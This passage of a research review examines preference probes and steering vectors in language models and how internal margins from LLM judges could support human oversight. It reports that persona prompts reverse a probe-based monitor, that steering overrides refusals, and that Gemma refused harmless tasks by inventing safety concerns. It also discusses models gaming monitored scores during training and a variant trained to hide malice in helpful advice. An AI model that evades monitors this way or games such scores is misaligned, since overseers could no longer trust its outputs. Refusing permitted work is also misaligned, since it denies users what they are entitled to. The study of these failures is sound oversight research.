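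The prompt is ambiguous because it describes the options as "observations about the state of the world", so the answer may depend on what the model already assumes about the world. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a model that assigns a low utility to the news that cancer has been cured because it believes a cure already exists.

In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and across changes in phrasing, punctuation and option labels. They also changed little when the question came after long software-engineering transcripts. This is good evidence that the overall pattern is stable, but these are all versions of essentially the same question. A correlation across many options can also stay high while a few utilities move by a few tenths, which is enough to halve an exchange rate.

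Changes to the format may matter more. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* cites a caution from Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) that how researchers elicit preferences substantially shapes what they measure. A ratio that holds only for forced choices between two pieces of news describes only how a model answers that kind of question.

### Utilities in the activations

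Fitted utilities summarize behavior, so they could predict a model's choices even if nothing inside the model resembled a utility. To look for an internal representation, Mazeika and colleagues had models read one event at a time and fitted linear probes to predict the mean and variance of its utility. They then used these values to predict which of two events the model would choose. Accuracy was near chance for small models, but in larger ones, up to Llama-3.3-70B, it approached that of the utilities fitted directly to choices.

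The probe might have detected only the type of event described. If a model usually prefers scientific discoveries to household gifts, a probe that detects those topics will predict many of the model's choices.

In *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, Sainath (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, involving 15 demographic groups, and found a direction that predicted these utilities from neutral sentences about the groups. All three models ranked marginalized groups highest. A similar difficulty arises here because the direction overlapped substantially with the one that encodes gender, so it partly reflects a description of the group rather than a preference.

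The same order existed in the models before instruction tuning, but tuning made the differences several times larger. The preferences may have become stronger, or the tuned models may only answer more consistently, which also makes the differences in fitted utilities larger.

### A direction that predicts which tasks a model chooses

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues studied choices with a small practical consequence, because the model had to carry out the task it picked. They fitted utilities to 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the activations at the end of the user's message, when the model had read only that task. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

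They fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to adjust its settings and tested it on the last 1,000. In another test, they left out each of 14 topics in turn and predicted the utilities of the tasks on the missing topic. These are the correlations between the predicted and fitted utilities:

| Model | New tasks | Unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

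To find out how much a description of the task could explain, Gilg and colleagues fitted another probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents what a text is about. This probe did worse than the probes fitted to the two chat models, and the gap was wider on unseen topics.

The forum report, an earlier account of the same project, gives figures for a smaller encoder. On unseen topics, the encoder's correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.82 for the probe on Gemma, so recognizing the topic can't account for everything the probe predicts. A probe on the version of Gemma trained only to predict text reached 0.63, so part of the signal existed before the model learned to act as a chatbot.

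### What a high correlation adds to a ranking

A probe that captured only the order of the tasks could score higher than 0.867, so a correlation of that size doesn't show that the probe recovers the distances between utilities. Suppose the utilities follow a bell curve, and replace each with its rank, which keeps the order but discards the distances. The correlation between the utilities and the ranks is √(3/π), or about 0.98, which is higher than any correlation in the table.

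*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities as a measure of how well a probe recovers the full preference ranking. Its probe had a correlation of 0.86 and correctly predicted 77% of choices between two tasks. If both sets of utilities follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.86 means that about 83% of pairs are in the right order. Noise in the choices themselves could explain why the probe predicted only 77% of them.

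The results for unseen topics are also limited because the researchers pooled all the topics before computing the correlation. A probe could achieve some correlation just by scoring fiction, which the model likes, above harmful requests, which it avoids. Computing the correlation within each topic would be a stricter test.

A fairer test of graded coding would check whether the probe's margins match the fitted gaps better than ranks alone do. But the fitted gaps come from the model's choices and an assumed noise curve, so a close match would only show that the probe predicts how consistently the model chooses. An independent measure of strength, such as how much extra work the model will accept to get the task it favours, would make the result more convincing.

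### Preferences that change with the prompt

A probe that detects only a task's content should give the same task the same score even when the model's preference changes. Gilg and colleagues changed preferences with instructions such as "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese". On tasks about the subject of the instruction, changes in the probe's score correlated at about 0.95 with changes in how often the model chose the task.

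They also made the instructions conflict with the type of task, for instance by telling a model to hate cheese and then offering a mathematics problem about cheese. The correlations were still 0.86 and 0.88 in two versions of this test. In another experiment, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or disliked a subject. Out of 50 tasks, the one on that subject showed the largest change in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

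These experiments rule out a probe that responds only to the task. They are weaker evidence that the score tracks how strong a preference is, because most of the instructions push the model either towards a task or away from it. If positive instructions raise both the score and how often the model chooses the task, and negative ones lower both, the two measures can correlate highly even if the points form only two clusters. Instructions that range from mild interest to obsession would show whether the score changes gradually with the strength of the preference.

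A more dramatic change comes from personas, which are characters that a prompt tells the model to play. Gilg and colleagues used an "evil" character who enjoys cruelty. They took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless version of each, and supplied answers that carried out both. They then read the probe's score at the end of each answer:

| Score for harmful minus harmless answers | Default assistant | Evil persona |
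|---|---|---|
| Preference vector, Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The preference vector reversed its order under the evil persona, while the text encoder kept the same order. A persona that claims to have its own experiences reduced the difference without reversing it, so not every persona prompt causes the reversal.

The difference reversed cleanly only on Gemma, and only at the end of the answer. On Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, it moved toward zero but didn't change sign. The encoder's score also moved by about 2.2 points under the evil persona, so a description of the conversation can explain some of the change.

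The size of the reversal is hard to interpret. The evil character's prompt describes an extreme taste for harm, yet the margin of +1.15 is only about a quarter of the assistant's margin in the other direction. The model may only partly adopt the character; in one example, Gemma refused to play the evil persona until steering changed its response. Or the direction may measure the assistant's preferences more accurately than the character's.

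### One probe for several personas

To test the second possibility, Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities for Gemma as the default assistant and as six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian. The probe trained on the assistant predicted every persona's utilities better than the assistant's own utilities did. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's utilities but at +0.243 with the probe's predictions.

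That is much better than assuming that all personas share the assistant's preferences, but 0.243 is still a weak correlation. A similar probe in the forum report got −0.16 on a sadistic character with the same name as the evil one. The two versions of the experiment differ in several details, so this kind of transfer may depend on how researchers build the probe.

Probes also predicted the preferences of the persona they were trained on better than those of the persona the model was playing. When probes trained on one persona were applied to activations from another, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's preferences and only 0.43 with those of the persona being played, across all 30 ordered pairs that excluded the assistant. A large margin may therefore reflect the preference of a persona other than the one the model is playing. Training on four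 personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

Transfer almost disappeared when the character came from further training rather than a prompt. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist. The assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe at +0.05 with the assistant's. Each probe worked on its own version of the model, with correlations of 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist, so preferences could be read from both versions, but apparently along different directions.

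The probe transferred better in smaller models. For eleven characters trained into Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary model's probe predicted each character's utilities better than the ordinary model's utilities did. For a twelfth variant, trained to hide malice in helpful advice, the probe's predictions correlated with the variant's utilities at 0.25, while the ordinary model's utilities correlated with them at −0.14. Further training therefore doesn't always prevent transfer, but the cause of the failure on Qwen is unknown. It might be the model's size, its design or the particular training.

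### Steering a choice

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the preference vector influences choices. While Gemma read two tasks, they added the vector to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from the activations for the other's. The largest change was 6% of the activations' average length. Across 150 pairs of tasks, each shown in both orders, the chance that Gemma chose the task with the added vector rose from about 0.01 at the most negative setting to 0.99 at the most positive. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

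Steering had a far weaker effect in the forum report. It shifted the probability of a choice by only about 17%, even though Gemma had no firm preference in any of the 300 pairs. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. The forum report used a probe from layer 31, where prediction worked best, but in the later experiments steering worked best at layer 23 and mostly between layers 17 and 26. The later experiments also allowed a larger change.

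Gilg and colleagues picked layer 23 in a trial with 50 other pairs, but they chose the 6% maximum after seeing the main results, and they describe the range as exploratory. The choice of maximum alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

Steering also worked under all six personas, moving the average probability from about 0.05 to 0.95. It could make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one. If the vector only made the model follow its prompt more closely, it would have pushed that persona toward the harmful task whichever task the researchers steered.

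The result did not replicate on Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe predicted utilities slightly better than on Gemma, but steering shifted choices by at most 0.06 across six layers, compared with 0.94 on Gemma at a similar setting. Much stronger steering raised the shift to at most 0.17. The test used only ten pairs, so it could have missed a modest effect, but an effect as large as Gemma's would have been obvious. So far, a preference direction that can be decoded and also strongly influences choices has been found in only one model.

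### Smooth curves and thresholds

On Gemma, the chance of choosing a task rises gradually as steering increases. This gradual rise could be an average over individual choices that each change abruptly, so it doesn't establish that the vector controls a graded quantity, such as how much better one task is.

Suppose that in four pairs the model favors B over A by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, and that it always picks the option that is ahead. Pushing toward A gives these results:

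| Push toward A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs where the model picks A | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Each choice flips once, but the average rises steadily. In this example, the pairs differ in strength. However, four pairs in which B always leads by 2.5 units could produce the same averages if random fluctuations of up to 2 units in either direction affected each choice. The pairs would then be identical in strength, and steering would only push them across a threshold.

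Results for individual pairs could distinguish the two cases. If the vector measures strength, a pair with twice the utility gap should need about twice the push to reverse. If the leads are equal, the push needed wouldn't depend on the gap. Comparing the push that flips each choice with the pair's fitted gap would therefore be a much better test than the average curve.

One result from Gilg and colleagues counts against a simple scale. They steered one task in each pair of harmless tasks, where the model should choose the steered task about half the time without steering. On a simple scale, raising a task's utility should change the odds as much as lowering it by the same amount. Instead, subtracting enough of the vector made Gemma reject the task every time, while adding it made Gemma choose the task only slightly more often. They suggest that most harmless tasks already have a value near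 the maximum. If so, equal steps along the vector don't correspond to equal steps in preference.

Results for graded answers are similar. In the forum report, steering at the point where the model starts its reply gradually raised its stated ratings of tasks in two of three formats. In the later experiments, Gemma's stated willingness to do a task rose from 0 to 12 out of 10. Gemma refused harmless requests at the low end by inventing safety concerns, but it also turned down work at the high end, as beneath it. Moving further along the vector therefore doesn't always make the model more willing to do what the user asks.

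### Whether the model relies on the vector

If the model relied on this one direction to choose, removing it should change the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations of every word, and 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. When they removed a random direction, only 75% to 96% stayed the same. This second result is odd, because a random direction normally accounts for only about 1.4% of the length of activations with 5,376 numbers, so removing it should have little effect.

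The information probably exists in other directions too. After removing the preference vector, the researchers could fit a new probe that predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics, and then repeat the process. The later probes failed on unseen topics, so the original vector seems to be the most general of these directions. Adding it influences Gemma's choices, but the deletion test gives no evidence that those choices depend on it.

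Patching shows where the model stores the choice itself. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma a message presenting two tasks in one order, then copied the activations from the end of that message into a run with the order reversed. This flipped the choice in 57% of cases.

In a smaller set of tests, the flip rate was 84% with the same two tasks, 75% when the labels changed from letters to numbers, and 31% when unrelated tasks replaced both. The activations therefore seem to carry both the position of the chosen task and its identity. This information is ordinal because it shows which task the model preferred but not how strongly. To test for strength of preference, researchers could copy activations from pairs with large and small utility gaps and check whether those from large-gap pairs change more of the model's other choices.

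### Value and truth on one axis

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, although Gilg and colleagues fitted it only to choices between tasks. They tested it on 500 true and 500 false statements that both Gemma and Qwen could classify reliably. The average scores of the two groups differed by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. When a prompt told Gemma to play a compulsive liar, the difference reversed to −1.84.

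Gilg and colleagues describe a related result from Lu, Song and Wang (2025), who extracted a single direction from activations recorded while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct stated value judgments. They named it the Valence-Assent Axis. Steering along it controlled the model's answers about what is good, whether a text is positive and whether a claim is true.

Gilg and colleagues report that Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, compared activations from stories about different emotions and identified 171 directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These directions also affected what the model wrote. A single preference vector might therefore combine several signals that usually occur together, such as enthusiasm for a task and the absence of alarm.

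If value and truth share a direction, a large margin could mean that one option is much better, or that one statement is clearly true and the other false. The liar experiment suggests that the direction follows what the current character would rather say, but lying changes both the preferred answer and the answer the model is about to give. Researchers could separate these two changes by having an honest character compare unwelcome truths with welcome falsehoods.

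## Using internal margins to oversee models

People can't read every pair of replies that a judge compares, but they can check some of them. A margin could help by showing which cases to check, by supplying labels for training, or by exposing verdicts that conflict with a model's activations. These uses demand different things of the margin:

- To label training data, its sign must be right, so that the better reply scores higher.
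- To choose which cases people check, wide margins must be right more often than narrow ones. The scale doesn't matter.
- To state the chance that people prefer a reply, the margin must be calibrated.

A confidence score can be calibrated and still be useless for choosing which verdicts to check. A judge that is right three times in four would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 75% confidence every time, but its right and wrong verdicts would all have the same score. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) found something close to this when it asked Llama-3.1-70B to state its confidence in its verdicts on MT-Bench. The stated confidence was off by 9.6 percentage points on average, compared with 14.5 for a measure based on the model's output probabilities. But a correct verdict had higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 48% of the time, no better than chance. With the measure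 based on output probabilities, the correct verdict scored higher 74% of the time.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A judge that can abstain decides the cases where its margin is wide and leaves the rest to people. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and risk is its error rate on those cases. A risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes as coverage grows.

Suppose a judge compares five pairs and gets three right. The table shows its accuracy, which is one minus the risk, as it takes on more pairs in order of confidence:

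| Verdicts, most confident first | 20% coverage | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 100% | 100% | 67% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong, right, wrong, right, right | 0% | 50% | 33% | 50% | 60% | 39% |

Both judges are right 60% of the time, but only the first judge's margins are useful. The average in the last column is the area under the accuracy curve. If margins were unrelated to accuracy, this area would be about 60%.

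Mukherjee and Sitaram measured this area for 50 judges on eight benchmarks, using either the verdict's margin or a probe's. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the area was 0.431 for the verdict and 0.822 for the probe, a gain of 0.39. Most of that gain comes from the probe's better answers, not from its knowing better when to abstain. Subtracting each method's overall accuracy from its area separates the two effects:

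| Benchmark | Verdict accuracy | Verdict area | Difference | Probe accuracy | Probe area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.456 | 0.431 | −0.025 | 0.758 | 0.822 | +0.064 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.684 | 0.744 | +0.060 | 0.840 | 0.921 | +0.081 |
| MT-Bench | 0.697 | 0.780 | +0.083 | 0.739 | 0.823 | +0.084 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.616 | 0.667 | +0.051 | 0.623 | 0.671 | +0.048 |
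| HH-RLHF | 0.582 | 0.622 | +0.040 | 0.563 | 0.592 | +0.029 |

If the abstention test used the simpler of the two probes and averaged verdicts over both orders, as this calculation assumes, accuracy accounts for about 0.30 of the 0.39. The judges' confidence was slightly misleading on LLMBar, but on the other benchmarks in the table, the verdict's margin predicted its mistakes almost as well as the probe's margin predicted the probe's mistakes.

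Mukherjee and Sitaram also tried a rule that used the probe only where it could be at least 90% accurate. Under this rule, they used the probe for every pair in RewardBench 2, 88% of the easy RewardBench pairs, and no pairs in the hard, subjective benchmarks.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Someone still has to decide how wide a margin must be before the judge's choice is accepted. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set this threshold using a calibration set of a few hundred pairs that people have already labeled. They start with a very strict threshold and count the judge's errors on the pairs that meet it. From that count they calculate a plausible upper bound on the true error rate. They then loosen the threshold step by step and stop before the bound passes the chosen limit.

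Suppose the limit is 10% and the judge accepts 200 pairs. With 12 errors, the observed rate is 6% and the upper bound at 90% confidence is about 9%, so the threshold passes. With 16 errors, the observed rate is 8%, which is still below the limit, but the threshold fails because the upper bound is about 11%.

The method needs only a confidence measure that roughly orders cases by their chance of error. The guarantee still holds if the measure is poor, but the judge must abstain more often to stay under the limit, which lowers coverage.

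Jung and colleagues computed their measure by showing the judge examples of one annotator's past choices, repeating this for five annotators, and averaging the results. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, this cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 21.7 points to 9.5. They describe the method as simulating annotators, but examples with random labels still cut the error to 11.3 points. Most of the improvement on that benchmark therefore came from something other than the annotators' preferences, perhaps from averaging over several prompts.

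They then arranged three judges in a cascade, from cheapest to most expensive. Mistral-7B passed uncertain cases to GPT-3.5, which passed its own uncertain cases to GPT-4. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the cascade decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 alone, deciding only the cases where it gave its verdict a probability of at least 90%, decided 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of splits. On chatbot conversations, the cascade reached over 80% agreement while deciding 79.1% of cases, and the two cheaper models decided 88% of those.

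Badshah and colleagues use a simpler measure of confidence. They show the judge each pair of replies in both orders and average the two probabilities it gives that the same reply is better. If a judge gives reply A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first and 15% when A comes second, the average is 55%. The judge's apparent confidence in the first order was mostly due to position.

The threshold is set using the verdicts that the judge accepts on the calibration set. For an error limit of 10%, each accepted verdict adds 0.1 if it is correct and subtracts 0.9 if it is wrong, and the total must reach at least 1. Ten correct verdicts are enough if there are no errors, but one error raises the requirement to 19 correct verdicts. In tests of four open models on three benchmarks, average error rates stayed between 9.7% and 9.9%, and coverage ranged from 25% to 98%. Accepting every verdict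 with a probability above 90% kept errors under the limit in only one of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

With a stricter error limit of 5%, Llama-3.1-70B decided only 7% of the MT-Bench pairs and Qwen2.5-7B only 2%. The guarantee is also weaker than that of Jung and colleagues because it limits the average error rate over many possible calibration sets. The error rate with the one set an engineer has could exceed the limit.

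Both teams measured confidence using output probabilities, but either procedure could also use a probe's margin. Neither guarantee accounts for people who disagree with the label, which matters most for contested pairs. If 60% of people prefer A and the judge picks A, Jung and colleagues count the verdict as correct.

A judge's confidence is a worse guide to whether people will agree with its choice when it must choose among many replies, because it spreads its probability over all of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement with people. When Qwen2.5-72B chose among summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with five candidates and 34% with twenty. Random confidence would give about 50%.

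Their solution is to narrow the candidates to a shortlist that probably contains the reply people prefer, then let the judge pick from it only when its top choice leads the runner-up by a wide enough margin. For choices within the shortlist, the figure fell from 34% to 2%. If the shortlist contains the preferred reply 90% of the time and the judge then picks it 95% of the time, the judge agrees with people 85.5% of the time overall. The combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist is at least as reliable when the judge's margin is wide as it is overall.

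Other systems respond differently when the judge is uncertain. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) describes a judge that returns both replies instead of choosing one, which sends the pair to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge of factual answers first looks up evidence and sends the answer for human review only if it is still uncertain.

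### Making training labels

DPO needs to know only which reply is better, so a probe can label its training data even if the sizes of its margins mean nothing. Mukherjee and Sitaram labeled pools of pairs in three ways, with a judge's verdicts, a probe on the same judge, and the original human labels. They trained small models on each version and tested them against human labels on new pairs:

| Benchmark and trained model | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
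|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| LLMBar, 3 billion | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5 billion, first judge | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5 billion, second judge | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| RewardBench 2, 3 billion | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.963 |

The apparently strong result in the first row comes from only 80 test pairs, of which the three models got 37, 63 and 66 right. The verdict labels were hardly better than random, so they were easy to beat. Short answers are usually right on this benchmark, so a model could score 0.787 just by learning to prefer them. The gains on RewardBench 2 were small, and a repeat of the last experiment showed none.

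Galatolo and Beloucif tested the idea on a larger scale. They fitted a probe to 500 labeled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and trained on the result. Another language model then compared the replies of this model with those of a model trained on original labels. These are the results for Qwen 3 14B, trained with DPO on HH-RLHF:

| Original labels used by the rival model | Probe-labeled model wins | Rival wins | Ties |
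|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47.0% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| 1,000 | 47.4% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| 2,500 | 35.4% | 56.4% | 8.2% |
| 5,000 | 36.2% | 57.4% | 6.4% |
| 50,000 | 31.6% | 65.6% | 2.8% |

For four of the five models tested, the original labels began to outperform the probe somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 pairs. A probe therefore made 500 labels as useful as perhaps two to five times as many, which is a real saving for a community that can't afford to label thousands of pairs.

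Some of that benefit may come from training on a hundred times as much text. The probe-labeled Qwen model won only 47.6% of comparisons against a model trained on 50,000 random labels, and lost 42.6%. On Nectar, where probes are more accurate, it won 55.8% and lost 36.8%, so label quality seems to matter too.

Galatolo and Beloucif also conclude that IPO, the variant of DPO with a fixed target margin, is least affected by the probe's mistakes, but their own controls cast doubt on this. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, models trained by IPO on random labels beat those trained on the more informative probe labels in all ten comparisons, so something other than label quality must have determined the results.

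### Choosing which pairs to train on

Engineers can also use margins to pick the most useful pairs from data that people have already labeled. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* proposes keeping the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit-reward margins, measured with a model that has already been through preference training. The argument is that the model finds these pairs hardest and so can learn the most from them. This use requires the margins to rank different pairs meaningfully by difficulty.

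The method selects the pairs with the lowest margins first, and these can be far below zero. If four pairs have margins of −3, −0.5, 0.1 and 2, it takes the pair at −3 first, although the model is least certain about the one at 0.1. DPO would weight these pairs' updates at 95%, 62%, 48% and 12% of the maximum, so the pair at −3 would have the strongest effect on training. But a strongly negative margin means that the model prefers the response labeled as worse, and the label may be wrong. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that margins in good data aren't negative, so it doesn't cover this case.

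The method worked fairly well. Models trained by DPO on the selected 10% beat those trained on all the data in seven of eight comparisons. This alone is weak evidence for the selection method, since a random 10% also beat the full data in four of the eight. But the selected pairs also beat the random 10% in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. Reward models gained less. They did better with the selected pairs than with a random 10% on all four datasets, but worse than with the full data on three.

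Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, criticize β-DPO, which uses the implicit-reward margin to adjust the penalty for drift. They object that the margin doesn't always reflect the quality of a pair. β-DPO trains more cautiously on pairs with large margins, on the theory that a model learns little from an obvious difference in quality. Their own method adjusts the penalty for each pair, and tends to adjust it in the opposite direction. A model trained this way beat GPT-4's answers 46.4% of the time after a correction for length, compared with 43.4% for β-DPO.

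Their evidence about the margin itself is a set of examples, and they took the β-DPO result from another paper, so neither settles the question. The objection is still plausible, because a small margin can have several causes. The replies may be equally good, the label may be wrong, or the text may be unlike anything in the scoring model's training data, where implicit rewards are less accurate. An engineer would want to skip the first kind, relabel the second and train on the third, but the margin is small in all three cases.

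### When a verdict and a probe disagree

The gap between judges' verdicts and their activations suggests a warning system that flags any case where the probe prefers one reply and the verdict names the other. In each such case exactly one of them is right, so the value of the warning depends on how often it is the probe:

share of disagreements where the probe is right = ½ + (probe accuracy − verdict accuracy) / (2 × disagreement rate)

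On LLMBar, Mukherjee and Sitaram's better probe had an accuracy of 0.846, compared with 0.456 for the verdicts. If the two disagreed on half the pairs, the probe would be right in 89% of the disagreements, and an engineer could replace the verdict with the probe's choice. On Chatbot Arena, the accuracies were 0.631 and 0.616. If the two disagreed on a fifth of the pairs, the probe would be right in only 54% of the disagreements.

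A warning of the second kind can still help people choose which verdicts to check. In the Chatbot Arena example, the verdict would be right on 46% of the flagged pairs and 65% of the others. The disagreement rates in both examples are assumptions, because Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the two signals' accuracy but didn't test disagreement as a warning.

For graded ratings, the model's rating and the probe's estimate must also be on the same scale. In the experiment by Haldar and colleagues, for instance, Gemma 3 usually rated the fluency of summaries lower than experts did. A warning based on the gap between its rating and an accurate probe's estimate would go off for most summaries, even though Gemma 3's only fault might be grading too harshly.

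A disagreement also doesn't show that a model is hiding its real opinion, because the model may never have used the information the probe reads.

### How a margin can stop working

A threshold or probe that works on one set of material can fail on another. A threshold's guarantees assume that the new cases and the calibration set were drawn at random from the same pool. Badshah and colleagues note that new kinds of questions, different prompts or strategic behavior by a model could break this assumption. Probes also often fail on benchmarks other than the one they were fitted to.

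Moving a probe to another judge is somewhat easier. Mukherjee and Sitaram fitted one to 49 judges and applied it to the fiftieth without using any of that judge's labels. The probe beat the new judge's own verdicts by 0.077 on average on LLMBar, but did slightly worse on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2.

If a model escalates only uncertain cases, reviewers will miss its confident mistakes. People should also review a random sample of the accepted verdicts. If 40 of 200 (20%) are wrong when the error limit was 10%, the threshold is no longer valid.

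The model's current persona can change what a margin means. A monitor that flagged answers with low scores on the preference vector would let harmful ones through when Gemma plays the evil character, because the order of the scores reverses. Gilg and colleagues warn in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* that this could affect any safety method that fits a probe under one persona and relies on it under another. They also found that steering along the same vector could override refusals and suppress ethical warnings. Engineers would need to test such a probe under the personas that users can bring about before relying on it.

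Further training can also make a probe fail, as it did with the sadistic version of Qwen, so engineers would need to test the probe after every update and refit it if necessary. They can reuse the same labeled pairs each time for human preferences, but have to collect the model's choices again when the probe measures its own preferences.

The hardest problem arises when engineers train a model to raise the score they are monitoring. Even simple selection inflates scores. Suppose a system writes 16 equally good replies, scores each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and picks the one with the highest score. That score will be about 1.8 too high on average. Training repeats this kind of selection many times, and a model can learn to produce whatever causes the errors. Lee and colleagues summarize earlier studies in which performance first rose and then fell as training took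 models further from where they started, both with separate reward models and with DPO and related methods.

Those studies concern rewards, and don't show how quickly a probe would stop being useful. But a probe's score can rise either because the outputs have improved or because the activations have changed in a way that makes the probe inaccurate, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. The uses above therefore conflict, because once engineers have trained a model on labels from a probe, a high score from that probe is no longer independent evidence that the model is good. They would need to keep another signal out of training and compare it with fresh human judgments.

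### Which uses need more than a ranking

If a margin shows only which of two replies is better, researchers can still use it to label data for DPO and to detect when a verdict differs from a probe's result. They can't use it to select training pairs by difficulty, because that requires comparing margins across pairs.

Abstention still partly works without the margins, because repeated rankings can stand in for confidence. Badshah and colleagues measured confidence only by whether a judge picked the same reply whichever order the two were shown in. This measure ranked a correct verdict above a wrong one 66% to 77% of the time, compared with 69% to 82% for the averaged probabilities. The size of the margin helped, but agreement alone accounted for most of the performance.

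Confidence doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do, even when it correctly ranks choices by how likely they are to be right. Suppose a judge has a 20% chance of choosing wrongly between two replies that differ by a typo, with a loss of 0.1 units if it does. On another pair, it has a 2% chance of preferring dangerous medical advice, with a loss of 100 units. The expected losses are 0.02 and 2. A system that sends its least confident choices to a person would send the typo and decide the medical question itself, although the medical question has a hundred times the expected loss.

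Sending people the cases with the most at stake requires measuring cardinal preference strength as well as the chance of error. The abstention tests above don't measure preference strength, because they count every mistake equally. A judge could meet a 10% error limit whether its ten mistakes in every hundred verdicts were choosing replies with typos or choosing dangerous ones. Researchers could weight each mistake by how much annotators would pay for the better reply, using data like Whitfill and Slocum's. They could then test whether using any internal margin to select cases for human review reduces the total weight of the mistakes people don't see.
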